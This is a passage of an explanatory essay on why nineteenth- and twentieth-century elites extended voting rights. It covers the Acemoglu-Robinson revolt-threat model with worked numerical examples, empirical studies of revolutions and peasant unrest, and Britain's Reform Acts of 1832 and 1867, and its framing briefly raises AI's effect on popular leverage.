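# How the need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers shaped political voice, and what AI would change

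## Why would those who hold power share it?

The franchise is the legal right to vote. In the early nineteenth century, the European states that elected a parliament gave it only to a small number of men with property. About 0.75 percent of the French could vote after the revolution of 1830. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 brought the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without the vote, according to *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000). By 1950 nearly every adult in both countries could vote.

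Many political economists argue that rulers granted rights in exchange for cooperation, because they needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight, or feared what those people would do if refused. The same reasoning has lately entered the debate over artificial intelligence, since rulers whose machines did the work and the fighting would have less reason to grant them. How far the argument applies to AI depends on how well it fits the history.

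### An expensive gift

Giving the poor the vote looks costly for the rich. In the standard theory of taxation, best known in the form Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard gave it in 1981, a majority sets the tax rate, so the voter in the middle of the income ranking decides it. Suppose the average income is 100, and the state taxes all income at 10 percent and divides the proceeds equally. Everyone receives 10. A voter who earns 300 pays 30 and opposes the tax, while a voter who earns 60 pays 6 and favors it. In this theory, if an elite (the group that controls the state before a reform and decides whether to share that control) gives the vote to enough people who gain from the tax, they will vote to tax the elite.

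People at the time could see that a wider vote might cost the rich money. Lord Elcho, a Liberal opponent of reform in the 1860s, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, though a world war fell in between. The political scientist Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, objects to this type of evidence because it treats whatever came after a reform as the reform's result. Economists still disagree about how much democracies redistribute in general. Whatever the actual effect, it is puzzling that the rich shared power, because many of them plainly expected to pay for it.

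The dates below come from Acemoglu and Robinson and from Ticchi and Vindigni's *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008). Authors often differ by a year or so, depending on whether they date a decision, a law or a first election. For example, Acemoglu and Robinson give 1919 for the first British women voters, but Parliament passed the law in 1918.

| Country | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1848; cut back in 1850; secure only under the Third Republic, after 1870 | 1945 |
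| Britain | In steps: 1832, 1867, 1884; last qualifications gone in 1918 | Some in 1918, all in 1928 |
| Germany | 1871, over the age of 25, for a weak parliament; full democracy in 1919 | 1919 |
| Sweden | 1909 for one chamber; full reform in 1918 | 1918 |
| Belgium | 1919 | 1948 |
| Italy | 1919 | 1946 |

The dates cluster around the two world wars, which is where Ticchi and Vindigni start. The clustering alone doesn't settle much. When the First World War ended, governments faced both millions of returning soldiers and revolutions in Russia and Germany, so a date of 1918 or 1919 fits a debt to soldiers and a fear of revolt equally well. Sweden doesn't fit the first explanation easily, because it stayed out of the war.

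Women's suffrage follows a different pattern again. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, sorts the countries that enfranchised women into four groups. In 44 percent of them, women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it; in 15 percent, a single reform covered all citizens; in 14 percent, the route was a hybrid, often during a return to democracy; and in the remaining 28 percent, a conqueror or colonial power imposed the reform. Theories that rulers share power because they need their own people cannot explain the imposed reforms, which were not bargains between local rulers and local women. *Democratization and the Franchise*, a review essay on three books about the struggle for voting rights, argues more broadly that most theories of why elites extend the franchise fail to account for the later extensions, to women, minorities and the poor.

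### What people can withhold

The right to vote is only one part of political voice, which is the ability of ordinary people to affect what rulers do, whether through votes, rights, organization or protest. German men over 25 could vote after 1871, but this gave them limited voice because their parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside. A strikers' committee may have considerable voice even if none of its members can vote.

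According to the account examined here, a group's political voice comes from its leverage, meaning the loss it can impose on rulers by refusing to cooperate or by revolting. Writers on the subject tend to group together several kinds of refusal that are more useful to consider separately.

Striking miners can halt a country's railways, but the loss falls on employers first. Rulers lose only to the extent that they own the firms, tax them or need what they produce. Workers' skills can add to their leverage. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of the conditions behind modern democracy and how automation might affect them, von Knebel (2026) reports the argument that late nineteenth-century employers came to accept public schooling because they depended on educated workers. But he points out that the gains from schooling took decades to arrive and spread across the whole economy, so a single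 factory owner had little reason to pay for it.

A landless laborer with no savings can withhold very little in taxes, while a merchant can withhold a lot. This may be why tax bargains so often favored people who were already well off. Rulers with mines or willing lenders can manage without taxes from either for a while.

Fighting differs from work and paying taxes because the effort is so hard to check. A state can conscript several hundred thousand men, but its officers can't see how hard each one is trying. Ticchi and Vindigni base their formal model of democratization on this difficulty, so they limit their claim to armies that conscript a large part of the population and exclude small professional forces.

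In practice the refusals often came together. The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995), describes resistance to the French army levy of 1793. Around Toulouse, people objected both to the levy and to the new taxes for it. Ticchi and Vindigni count women's factory work in wartime as part of a country's "military effort". That is reasonable for their purposes, but a munitions worker who walks out is withholding labor, and a government can replace her in ways that it cannot replace an infantryman. The distinction between needing workers, taxpayers and soldiers matters most when those needs change at different speeds. A king who hires foreign regiments no longer depends on his subjects to fight, but he probably depends more on their taxes.

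### Soldiers first: Weber, Hintze and Tilly

The military version of the argument is the oldest. The German sociologist Max Weber declared in *General Economic History*, a set of lectures published after his death in 1920, that the "basis of democratization is everywhere purely military in character". He reasoned that disciplined infantry beat aristocratic champions, so communities that wanted to win had to arm commoners, who gained political power as a result. Ticchi and Vindigni quote this passage at the head of their paper but leave out Weber's next sentence, which adds that the power of money also played its role. The omission matters a little, because Weber was writing about ancient and medieval cities, where many of the foot soldiers were men of means who bought their own equipment. They could have refused to pay as well as to fight, so applying Weber's claim to the conscripts of 1914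 takes a further argument.

In a lecture in Dresden in February 1906, published in Spanish in 2006 as *Organización Militar y Organización del Estado*, the historian Otto Hintze treated armies and states as having one continuous history. He held that the state was originally a military organization, with army and state "virtually identical", according to the encyclopedia article *Otto Hintze*. Tilly later made a similar point when he wrote that "war made the state and the state made war". A contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) complains that readers have reduced this to "more war, more state", which fits Tilly's early work but not his later book *Coercion, Capital, and European States*.

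Hintze and Tilly were mainly explaining state capacity, the ability of a government to tax and administer, rather than the vote. A state can acquire plenty of that capacity without consulting anyone. Brian Downing argued in 1992 that the wars of early modern Europe wiped out parliaments across much of the continent. Ticchi and Vindigni accept this but reply that professional soldiers fought those wars. So war by itself predicts little about political voice. If Weber was right, voice should depend on who has to do the fighting and whether rulers can get them to do it without asking.

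### Revolt is a different kind of power

A group can threaten rulers without being useful to them. An unemployed crowd in a capital city does no factory work and pays almost no tax, but it can still storm a ministry. Conversely, farm laborers may grow all of a country's food but be too scattered to threaten anyone. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of reform, the poor threaten to seize the property of the rich, but the income of the rich does not depend on the work of the poor. Such a theory can explain why rulers extended the vote without assuming that they needed workers or soldiers, so evidence for it does not necessarily show that this need existed.

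Soldiers who mutiny use both the power to refuse service and the power to threaten a takeover. When German army units revolted in 1918, the same men did both.

Von Knebel doubts that rulers' fear of being removed from power was the main force behind modern democracy. His evidence is that countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. This seems a weak test, since European governments were alarmed by riots, strikes and disloyal troops, none of which depends on how many citizens own guns.

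### When conceding pays

In all of these arguments, rulers make a concession when it reduces their expected losses from refusal or revolt by more than they lose by making it. They grant the vote, which is a major concession and hard to take back, only when a smaller one would not be enough.

Let *L* be the loss that the group can impose, *p* the chance that it acts if rulers offer nothing, *p′* the chance that it acts after a concession, and *C* what rulers give up by conceding. Conceding benefits rulers when (*p* − *p′*) × *L* > *C*. As an invented example, suppose that a refusal would impose a loss of 40 on the elite and has an even chance of happening.

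| Rulers' choice | Cost of the measure | Chance of refusal | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concede nothing | 0 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| A gift that people trust to last | 5 | 10% | 4 | 9 |
| A gift that people expect to vanish | 5 | 40% | 16 | 21 |
| The vote | 12 | 0% | 0 | 12 |
| Repression | 15 | 0% | 0 | 15 |

If people trust that a cheap gift, such as higher pay or a pension, will last, the elite gives it to them and keeps its monopoly of power. If they expect the gift to disappear once the danger has passed, offering it leaves the elite worse off than conceding nothing, and granting the vote becomes the option with the smallest loss. If the damage that the group can do is halved, from 40 to 20, the elite loses 10 by conceding nothing and still loses 12 by granting the vote, so it concedes nothing unless people will accept the gift.

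Repression belongs in the table because real rulers always had that option. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014), the rulers can extend the franchise, repress or risk revolution, and they choose democracy over repression only where force is costly or democracy would not hurt the elite much.

That last condition shows that reform depends on more than leverage. Reform also becomes likelier when those in power have less to lose by extending the vote, even if the excluded have gained no strength. Carles Boix argued along these lines in 2003, as von Knebel recounts. When the gap between rich and poor narrows, or when the rich can move their capital abroad, democracy would expose the rich to less taxation, so they resist it less. Inequality can therefore make reform more or less likely, because it gives the poor more reason to revolt, as Acemoglu and Robinson stress, but also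 gives the rich more to lose by letting them vote.

The rule is also easy to abuse. Anyone can claim after a reform that the rulers must have expected to lose more by refusing it than by agreeing to it, and the reform alone can't disprove the claim. The rule can be tested against history only if someone measures leverage separately, by counting strikes, soldiers or riots, and then checks whether concessions followed.

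### Rival explanations

Four other explanations do not depend on rulers needing the people they enfranchise, and most do not depend on fear of revolt either. The first is that elites came to see exclusion as unjust. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this for British women but not for poor men, since the writings of Rousseau and Paine had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden reformed. The second is that parties enfranchise people whose votes they hope to win. Teele and Przeworski both find this persuasive for women's suffrage, but Przeworski concludes that the poorer classes had to fight for the vote. The third is that a middle class unsure of its hold on power enfranchises workers to gain allies, although most middle-class politicians in Britain seem to have dreaded the workers' votes. Finally, governments may copy their neighbors. Copying is hard to distinguish from fear because,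 as Aidt and Jensen point out, news of a revolution abroad can inspire rebels at home and alarm their rulers at the same time.

### Winning the vote and keeping it

The reasons people got the vote may not explain why they still have it. Armies go home after a war, and strikes end. If rulers constantly reapplied the bargaining rule, they would withdraw the vote as soon as they stood to lose less by refusing it than by allowing it.

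Von Knebel treats the rise of democracies and their survival as separate questions. He points to their performance to explain their survival. He cites a 2019 study by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that income per head rises by about 20 percent after a country democratizes, and other studies showing that democracies win most of their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully. This evidence helps explain why democratic states hold their own against other states, but a president who would personally gain from ending elections may not care that the country would be poorer in twenty years.

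Acemoglu and Robinson offer a more direct reason. Their model assumes that nobody can rescind the vote, and they defend this by noting that once political parties exist, shutting people out again harms those who do it. If so, having the vote helps people keep it, because it lets them build organizations that can impose losses long after the original strike or war is over.

That protection takes time to build. Parisian workers forced the government to grant universal male suffrage in 1848. That June the army crushed their uprising, and in 1850 new restrictions took the vote away from 2.8 million men.

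## The threat of revolt and the vote as a binding promise

A handout can substitute for the vote only if people trust it to last. Acemoglu and Robinson built their model of the European reforms around the reasons people might doubt that it will.

### How the model works

The population consists of a poor majority and a rich elite, which starts with all the political power. Everyone owns some capital, a single measure that covers land, machines and skills. Each unit of capital earns *A* per year in the market, where the state can tax it. Its owner can instead use it at home, where it earns only *B* but escapes the tax. This limits how high the tax can usefully go. If *A* is 1 and *B* is 0.6, a tax above 40 percent raises nothing, because everyone uses their capital at home.

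A revolt is possible in some years and hopeless in others. The chance that any given year is dangerous for the elite is *q*, whatever happened the year before. In a dangerous year the poor can seize the country's capital, though the fighting destroys part of it and leaves them only a fraction, μ. Each year then runs in the same order:

1. Everyone learns whether a revolt is possible.
2. The elite either extends the vote or keeps power and chooses a tax, whose proceeds everyone shares equally.
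3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax.
4. People put their capital to use and receive their incomes.

In a year when revolt threatens, the elite would like to promise to keep taxing itself to benefit the poor. But in the next quiet year the poor can't threaten the elite, so it will set the tax at zero, and the poor know this. Economists call this a commitment problem. Nobody believes a promise of future benefits if the person who makes it will later gain by breaking it. Extending the vote solves the problem because it changes who sets the tax in quiet years.

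### A worked example

Suppose 80 percent of people are poor. The average person owns 1 unit of capital, a poor person 0.5 and a rich person 3. People value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, so a steady income of 1 a year is worth 10 today. A revolt leaves the poor with half the economy, so μ is 0.5.

In the formulas below, λ is the share of the population that is poor, *h* is the capital of a poor person, *H* is the average capital, and β is the discount factor, 0.9.

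| What happens | Value to a poor person | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | *Ah* / (1 − β) | 5 |
| Revolt | μ*AH* / λ(1 − β) | 6.25 |
| Democracy | [*Bh* + (*A* − *B*)*H*] / (1 − β) | 7 |
| Largest possible handout, in dangerous years only | Democracy's value minus β(1 − *q*)(*A* − *B*)(*H* − *h*) / (1 − β) | 7 − 1.8 × (1 − *q*) |

Half of the economy, shared among 80 percent of the people, gives each of them 0.625 a year, compared with 0.5 under the old order. The poor therefore gain by revolting if the elite does nothing. This condition is called the revolution constraint, and in the example it holds whenever μ exceeds 0.4. Under democracy the poor majority sets the highest workable tax, 40 percent. A poor person pays 0.2, receives 0.4 and ends up with 0.7 a year, so democracy is better for the poor than revolt. If μ were above 0.56, the poor would gain more from revolt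 than even from democracy, and no concession could prevent a revolt.

A rich person's prospects are worth 30 if the elite never pays any tax, 22 under democracy and nothing after a revolt. The elite will therefore extend the vote if that is the only way to prevent a revolt, but it would rather pay handouts, because these cost it nothing in years without a threat of revolt.

The handout may not be enough, though. The most the elite can give a poor person in one year is an extra 0.2. If the poor expect no further dangerous years, this raises the value of the old order from 5 to only 5.2, and they revolt. If every year were dangerous, the handouts would never stop, and the old order would be worth as much to the poor as democracy. The old order with the largest possible handouts is worth the same as revolt when 7 − 1.8 × (1 − *q*) equals 6.25, which gives a threshold of about 0.58 that Acemoglu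 and Robinson call *q*\*. With *q* at 0.3, the old order is worth at most 5.74, so the elite has to offer the vote. With *q* at 0.8, it is worth up to 6.64, and a tax of about 30 percent in dangerous years is enough to prevent a revolt.

### Welfare for the well organized

Surprisingly, people who can often threaten their rulers are less likely to win the vote in the model. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret a high *q*, meaning frequent chances to revolt, as a sign of good organization. If the poor will be able to revolt again next year, they can trust the elite to pay again then. They need the vote most when today's opportunity may not come back.

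Their example is Germany, which in the late nineteenth century had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labor movement. Britain and France had no strong socialist parties, yet they extended the franchise, while Germany's chancellor, Bismarck, set up a welfare state in the hope of preventing revolution.

The comparison is suggestive, but the German case fits the model imperfectly. German men already had the vote after 1871, but the parliament they elected was weak, so the model fits only if "the vote" means control of the government. Social insurance is also an odd example of a handout that stops when the danger passes. Acemoglu and Robinson note that governments find social security programs harder to cut than other benefits, and they wonder whether rulers chose such programs partly for that reason. If so, Bismarck's pensions were binding promises too, and may have worked for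 a reason that has little to do with how often workers could threaten him.

The model can explain Germany's eventual democratization. When the army collapsed in 1918, the poor presumably stood to gain much more from a revolt than before. In the example, raising μ from 0.5 to 0.55 lifts the threshold from 0.58 to about 0.93, so handouts that used to be enough no longer are.

Inequality has a similar effect. If a poor person's capital falls from 0.5 to 0.45 while the average stays at 1, the threshold rises to about 0.77. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why inequality rose and then fell in many industrializing countries. In their account, the rich keep investing while the poor can't afford to, until the gap is so wide that handouts cannot prevent a revolt. The elite then extends the vote, the new voters tax the rich, and the poor can start to accumulate capital. France fits this pattern,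 with the richest tenth's share of income falling from around 50 percent in 1870 to 45 percent in 1890 and 36 percent in 1929. Germany fits less well, because most researchers put its peak of inequality around 1900, almost two decades before it became a democracy.

Concessions can also remove the need for democracy by making a country more equal. After the communist advance in China, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of its own between 1949 and 1953. Neither democratized until much later. Taking back land is harder for a government than stopping a yearly payment, so these reforms suggest that a concession can be believable without including political power.

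### The correction

Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to their paper in June 2018. Dower, Finkel and colleagues note in their comment on the correction, *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), that it concerns the paper's first proposition. This proposition formally states the threshold result that the elite always answers a threat with the vote below *q*\* and always with handouts above it.

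The example shows a problem with the first half of that statement. Let *q* be 0.3, and suppose everyone expects the elite to extend the vote at the next threat. The elite could pay a single handout today and wait. The handout and the expected democracy would together be worth about 6.66 to the poor, so they would not revolt. But the elite could do the same at the next threat, and the next, so nobody has reason to expect the vote. If nobody expects it, the handout isn't enough and the elite has to offer the vote. The same circle arises for every *q* between about 0.12 and 0.58.

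Game theorists resolve this kind of circularity by letting the players choose at random. With *q* at 0.3, the calculation works if the elite extends the vote in about one dangerous year in four and otherwise pays the largest handout, and the poor respond to that handout by revolting about 6 percent of the time. As *q* rises toward 0.58, the chance that a threat brings the vote falls to zero. The sharp threshold disappears, but people who threaten more often are still less likely to get the vote. Revolutions can also happen in this version, whereas in the published solution the elite always prevents them.

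The threshold is also lower in an appendix to the original paper, where Acemoglu and Robinson let the poor remember how the elite behaved. If the elite skimps on handouts in a quiet year, the poor refuse all handouts the next time they are able to revolt, and they revolt unless they get the vote. Fear of this can make the elite give handouts in quiet years too. In the example, handouts can then work instead of the vote once *q* exceeds roughly 0.15. The elite can therefore keep power in many situations where it would have had to share it if the poor did not remember its past behavior.

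### What the result depends on

The revolt in this model always succeeds, but real revolts often fail, which makes handouts more attractive to the poor. If a revolt had an even chance of success and failure left the poor with the 5 they get under the old order, revolting would be worth about 5.6 to them, and the original threshold would drop from 0.58 to 0.24.

In the model, the poor also act as one person. In reality, each of them might prefer to stay at home while others take the risk, since one more rebel hardly affects the outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson rule out this free riding by assuming that rebels can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who did not take part. That is plausible for land, which rebels can divide among themselves, but much less so for a new constitution, which benefits people who stayed at home just as much. The model also leaves out the problem of coordination, where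 people may hold back only because they expect everyone else to.

The argument depends even more on the assumption that nobody can take the vote away. If the elite could withdraw it as soon as the threat of revolt passed, the poor would get high taxes on the rich only in years when revolt was a threat. Handouts give them the same thing, so the vote would be no more believable as a promise than money.

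Finally, the elite in the model has no police or army to put down a revolt, and it cannot enfranchise people gradually. Giving the vote to some of the poor while leaving them a minority of voters would not bind the rich, who would still set the tax. Yet Britain extended the vote in steps, and Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class to the model would allow for this.

### Revolutions in neighboring countries

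The original paper supports the model with short histories of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, which are open to dispute. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that the paper misreads the statements by Earl Grey that it cites as evidence about the British reform of 1832. Testing the model statistically requires a separate measure of how threatened a government felt.

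Aidt and Jensen use revolutions in other countries, which domestic politics probably did not cause. They recorded 42 European revolutions between 1820 and 1938, following Tilly's definition of a revolution as a period of at least a month in which two armed camps with substantial popular support each control important parts of the state. Their main tests use the 16 largest. One version counts these equally, and others give more weight to revolutions in countries that were nearby or had a related language.

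In 12 Western European countries, one additional revolution elsewhere went together with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. Because each year's franchise builds on the last, the estimated long-run effect is around 30 points. The odds that a country would pass a major suffrage reform in the same year rose by 75 percent. If the chance of reform had been 4 percent, it would have become nearly 7 percent. The effect was weaker in countries farther from the revolution. It was smaller but still present in a sample that also included countries from Eastern and Southern Europe.

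The timing in 1848 fits the theory well. The revolution in Paris began on February 22, and the rulers of Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium announced concessions between March 18 and March 29. The later cases fit less well. For 1915, the study pairs a Danish reform with a revolution in Portugal that broke out three days after the Danish announcement, and it traces Britain's 1918 reform back to a 1912 bill. The result is similar when the study uses only the previous year's revolutions, which removes such cases.

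A more serious difficulty is that revolutions tend to come in waves that hit all of Europe at once. Anything else that swept the continent in the same year, such as a new political idea or a bad harvest, could produce the same pattern. Comparing countries only with each other within each year would address this, but country and year together predict 98 percent of the variation in the simple count of revolutions, which leaves almost nothing to compare. The count weighted by distance leaves some variation, and with it the estimate holds up, but with less certainty. It is significant only at the 10 percent level for revolutions in the same year, and at the 5 percent level for those of the year before.

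Aidt and Jensen tried to measure the spread of ideas by recording where some 370 liberal writers and politicians lived each year. Adding this measure did not change the estimated effect of revolutions. They also calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the main result. That is only partly reassuring, because some of their measures are crude. Education, for instance, is recorded only as whether more than 60 percent of children attended primary school.

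Even if revolutions abroad did cause reforms, fear may not have been the whole reason. Aidt and Jensen acknowledge that politicians who already wanted reform could use the news from Paris to win an argument with their colleagues. Their test also provides little evidence about the commitment problem. It examines whether threats led to wider voting rights, but their version of the theory leaves out handouts, so it doesn't address why rulers didn't pay people off instead.

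Across these countries, revolutions abroad led to less reform where incomes were more unequal. Aidt and Jensen expected this from their own model, which includes repression, but it complicates the original theory, in which a wider gap between rich and poor makes it harder to avoid extending the vote.

The same data offer some support for the idea that war widened the franchise. Being at war was associated with an increase of about four percentage points in the share of men who could vote. But war did not reliably predict when countries passed reforms, and the First World War had no clear effect beyond that of other wars. The study was not designed to test theories about soldiers, and its single marker for "at war" treats a colonial expedition much like a mass mobilization.

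### Russian peasants in the 1860s

Neither the four histories nor the European data test the model's strangest prediction, that frequent unrest should make representation less likely. Testing it requires knowing how much unrest there was in the years before a reform and comparing places that the same government treated differently.

Russia under Tsar Alexander II offers such a comparison. In 1861 he freed the serfs, peasants who had been legally bound to a landlord. Three years later he created the zemstvo, a body of local self-government that could levy taxes, in most of European Russia. Peasants received more seats in some districts than in others. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2018) compared the peasants' representation in each district with the frequency of peasant unrest there during the previous decade.

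Records of unrest are incomplete, and another feature of a district might have affected both its unrest and its seats. Castañeda Dower and colleagues therefore relied on differences in unrest that they could trace to the district's history of serfdom and its religious divisions. They found that peasants received less representation in districts with a history of unrest, as the model predicts for places with a high *q*.

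This is consistent with the European results. A revolution abroad gives the excluded a sudden and probably brief opportunity, and in the model brief opportunities are the ones that force rulers to give up power. The Russian study measures how regularly peasants caused trouble, which is closer to *q*.

There are other possible reasons for the Russian pattern. The government may have been reluctant to give a tax-raising assembly to peasants it considered dangerous. The method also requires that serfdom affected the number of seats only through unrest. This is a strong assumption, because districts with many serfs also had landlords who wanted to keep peasants out of power. More importantly, Castañeda Dower and colleagues found that later redistribution did not follow the pattern the commitment mechanism implies. So the model correctly predicts where peasants got fewer seats, but its explanation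 may be wrong.

### Rebels, not workers

All of this evidence concerns people whose leverage came from their ability to revolt, not from their work. In the worked example, a rich person would still earn 3 a year if all the poor stayed home from work but did not revolt. The only way to apply pressure by withholding production in this model is to move capital out of the tax collector's reach. That protects the rich by keeping the tax from rising above 40 percent.

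The distinction is harder to draw in historical cases. A "demonstration strike" and a broad suffrage movement helped bring about Sweden's reform of 1909, and in November 1918 workers' protests convinced Swedish conservatives that a revolution was possible. Acemoglu and Robinson count both episodes as evidence for the threat of revolt. But a general strike also stops factories and railways. The Swedish elite faced both dangers at once, and it's difficult to tell from its concessions which it feared more.

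## Britain's Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884

Britain widened its electorate three times in the nineteenth century without a revolution or a defeat in a major war. Each reform had to pass a parliament whose members owed their seats to the old rules. Historians have unusually full records of what these men said and how they voted, especially for 1832.

### Who gained the vote

Before 1832, a man's right to vote in England depended on where he lived. In the counties, he needed property worth 40 shillings a year. The boroughs, which were towns with their own members of parliament (MPs), each used one of six sets of rules, and some had fewer than a dozen voters. Dunwich in Suffolk still elected two MPs although the sea had covered all but one of its eight medieval parishes. Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds had no MPs of their own.

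The 1832 Act abolished many of the smallest boroughs, gave seats to the industrial cities and set uniform property qualifications for voting. The 1867 Act lowered the qualifications in the towns, and the 1884 Act lowered them in the countryside.

| Act | Who gained the vote | Main property rules | Voters before | Voters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Middle-class townsmen and better-off tenant farmers | Boroughs: occupying property worth £10 a year. Counties: renting land for £50 a year, or holding certain leases worth £10 | 344,000 to 450,000 (England) | 620,000 to 800,000 (England) |
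| 1867 | Working-class householders in towns | Boroughs: any householder who paid local property taxes, and lodgers paying £10 a year. Counties: occupying property rated at £12 a year | 1.4 million | 2.52 million |
| 1884 | Farm laborers, miners and other householders in the counties | The borough rules of 1867, now applied everywhere | At least 2.52 million | About 5 million |

The English estimates for 1832 come from Aidt and Franck's *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). These estimates vary partly because nobody knows how many qualified men never voted. Acemoglu and Robinson provide the later figures, which appear to cover the whole United Kingdom. For 1884, they report only that the electorate doubled again, so 5 million is approximate.

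*Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues) puts the electorate before 1832 at less than 5 percent of adult men, which seems too low. About a quarter of England's 14 million people were adult men, so 344,000 voters would be roughly 10 percent of adult men. Even after the 1884 Act, only a little over half of adult men could vote.

### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began smashing threshing machines and burning haystacks. The unrest spread across much of southern and eastern England over the following months. It became known as the Swing riots, after the mythical Captain Swing, whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers and landowners.

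The riots were at their height on November 22, when the new prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Grey led the Whigs, an aristocratic party that favored limited reform, against the Tories, whose leaders opposed any. Acemoglu and Robinson take his words as a statement of motive, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because Grey wanted reluctant lords to accept a bill and so had good reason to mention revolution. He and other leading Whigs had also supported reform long before the riots.

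Aidt and Franck looked for better evidence in the election of April to June 1831. Grey had called it after his bill survived in the House of Commons by a single vote, and it became in effect a referendum on reform. On average across the 244 English constituencies, the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 Swing riots and found that an average of 9.5 took place within 10 kilometers of each constituency.

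Because riots might have been more common in places that already leaned toward reform, Aidt and Franck controlled for each constituency's 1826 vote, its MPs' votes on an earlier proposal to give seats to Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds, and its economy, voting rules and dependence on a patron. With these held constant, each additional riot nearby was associated with a 0.47 percentage point rise in the Whig share. They say the riots explain about half of the Whig gain, but by their own figures, in which the riots raised the share from 42.9 to 48.1 percent, the proportion is closer to 40 percent.

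They also compared constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that had one or none, and found a difference of about 14 points. A third method used the way the unrest spread. The riots began near the village of Sevenoaks and followed the main roads, so a constituency's walking distance from Sevenoaks predicts how many it had. If that distance affected the election only through the riots, researchers can use it to separate the riots' effect from hidden local differences. This method gives an estimate of 2.5 points per riot, five times the first estimate.

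The estimated effect per riot seems too large. Multiplied by 9.5 riots, it comes to 24 points, but the Whigs gained only 14. This implies that they would have lost ground without the riots, although they were campaigning on a popular bill. Distance from Sevenoaks is also hard to separate from distance from the southeast. Once the calculation includes latitude and longitude, distance from Sevenoaks becomes a weak predictor of riots.

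The checks are more persuasive than any single estimate. Being near a riot does not predict how constituencies voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835, so the affected places did not simply lean Whig all along. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no clear effect, which suggests that voters reacted to what happened near their homes. The riots seem to have won the Whigs a substantial number of the seats they gained, though probably not all of them.

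However, the rioters did not get the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers enfranchise the people who threaten them. The 1832 Act left out farm laborers and most factory workers, and enfranchised middle-class men who might otherwise have led them. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor. If so, fear contributed to the reform, but the vote was not a promise to redistribute wealth to the rebels.

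### The vote in the Commons

Fear seems to have mattered less in the parliamentary vote that preceded the election. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck studied how 466 English MPs voted on March 22, 1831, when the bill passed its second reading by 302 to 301. Most followed their party, but 37 English Tories supported the bill and 8 English Whigs opposed it. Aidt and Franck tested whether unrest, peaceful meetings or petitions in the places the MPs represented could explain these choices.

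The Swing riots had no detectable effect on the MPs. This is compatible with the election result, because many MPs spent the winter in London while voters lived near the riots. Violence in towns did have an effect when Aidt and Franck considered it alone, but that effect was no longer statistically significant once they included petitions and peaceful reform meetings, both of which remained significant.

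Aidt and Franck conclude that public opinion moved MPs more than fear of revolution did, but the two are harder to separate than their categories suggest. An MP could learn from a large peaceful meeting both how strongly people felt and how many might turn out if the next one were violent. The procession for reform through London in October 1831, which one newspaper estimated at 300,000 people, could have alarmed a nervous minister more than a small riot.

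Self-interest mattered too. The bill raised the number of county seats from 80 to 144, and MPs for county seats were 27 percentage points more likely than other MPs to support it. But MPs whose boroughs faced abolition were no more likely than others to oppose it, after controlling for party. Industrialists made up twice as large a share of the bill's supporters as of its opponents.

This last finding partly fits Humberto Llavador and Robert Oxoby's 2005 theory that industrial and landed elites compete for control of the government, and that industrialists gain by enfranchising workers who would support industry. But the 1832 bill enfranchised few workers, and its supporters won over landowners with extra county seats instead of outvoting them, so it looks more like a deal between the two elites.

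The majority was a single vote, so almost any influence could have decided the result. Aidt and Franck estimate that raising petitions from a low to a high level would have won over about ten MPs, and the same change in urban violence eight to eleven. Both effects were large enough to matter, but the margin was too narrow to credit the outcome to either one.

### The Days of May

The House of Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831. When the Lords obstructed a revised version the following May, Grey resigned, and King William IV asked the Duke of Wellington, a Tory opponent of reform, to form a government. Riots and protests, later called the Days of May, broke out in the industrial Midlands and the North. The king gave up on a Tory government and promised Grey that he would create enough new lords to pass the bill. The Tory lords then let it through to keep their majority.

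This is the best evidence for fear of revolt in any of the three reforms. Those who had resisted longest conceded within weeks of the unrest. The lords also had a tactical reason to give way, but only because the king had made a promise he had been unwilling to make before. Middle-class reform societies backed the protests and may have helped to organize them, so here the people applying the pressure included some who would gain the vote. Investors apparently worried as well. According to Aidt and Franck, Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt found in 2015 that the interest rate on British government bonds rose before the reform and fell immediately after it.

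### Disraeli's larger reform

In 1866 the Liberal government of Lord John Russell proposed a moderate extension of the vote. Conservatives led by Benjamin Disraeli joined with right-wing Liberals to defeat the proposal as too generous, and the government fell. The Conservatives took office with 290 seats against the Liberals' 360. Disraeli first offered a smaller reform, which could not win a majority, and then passed one more radical than the bill he had defeated.

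The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb argued in 1966 that competition between the parties for new votes explains this reversal. Disraeli later encouraged this interpretation. *Democracy and International Conflict* (Vesperoni and Wärneryd, 2016) quotes an 1872 speech in which he claimed that the Act rested on confidence that most of the people were "Conservative", and that the working classes were proud of the empire. He was speaking at a party banquet five years after the Act, so he had both time and reason to offer a flattering explanation.

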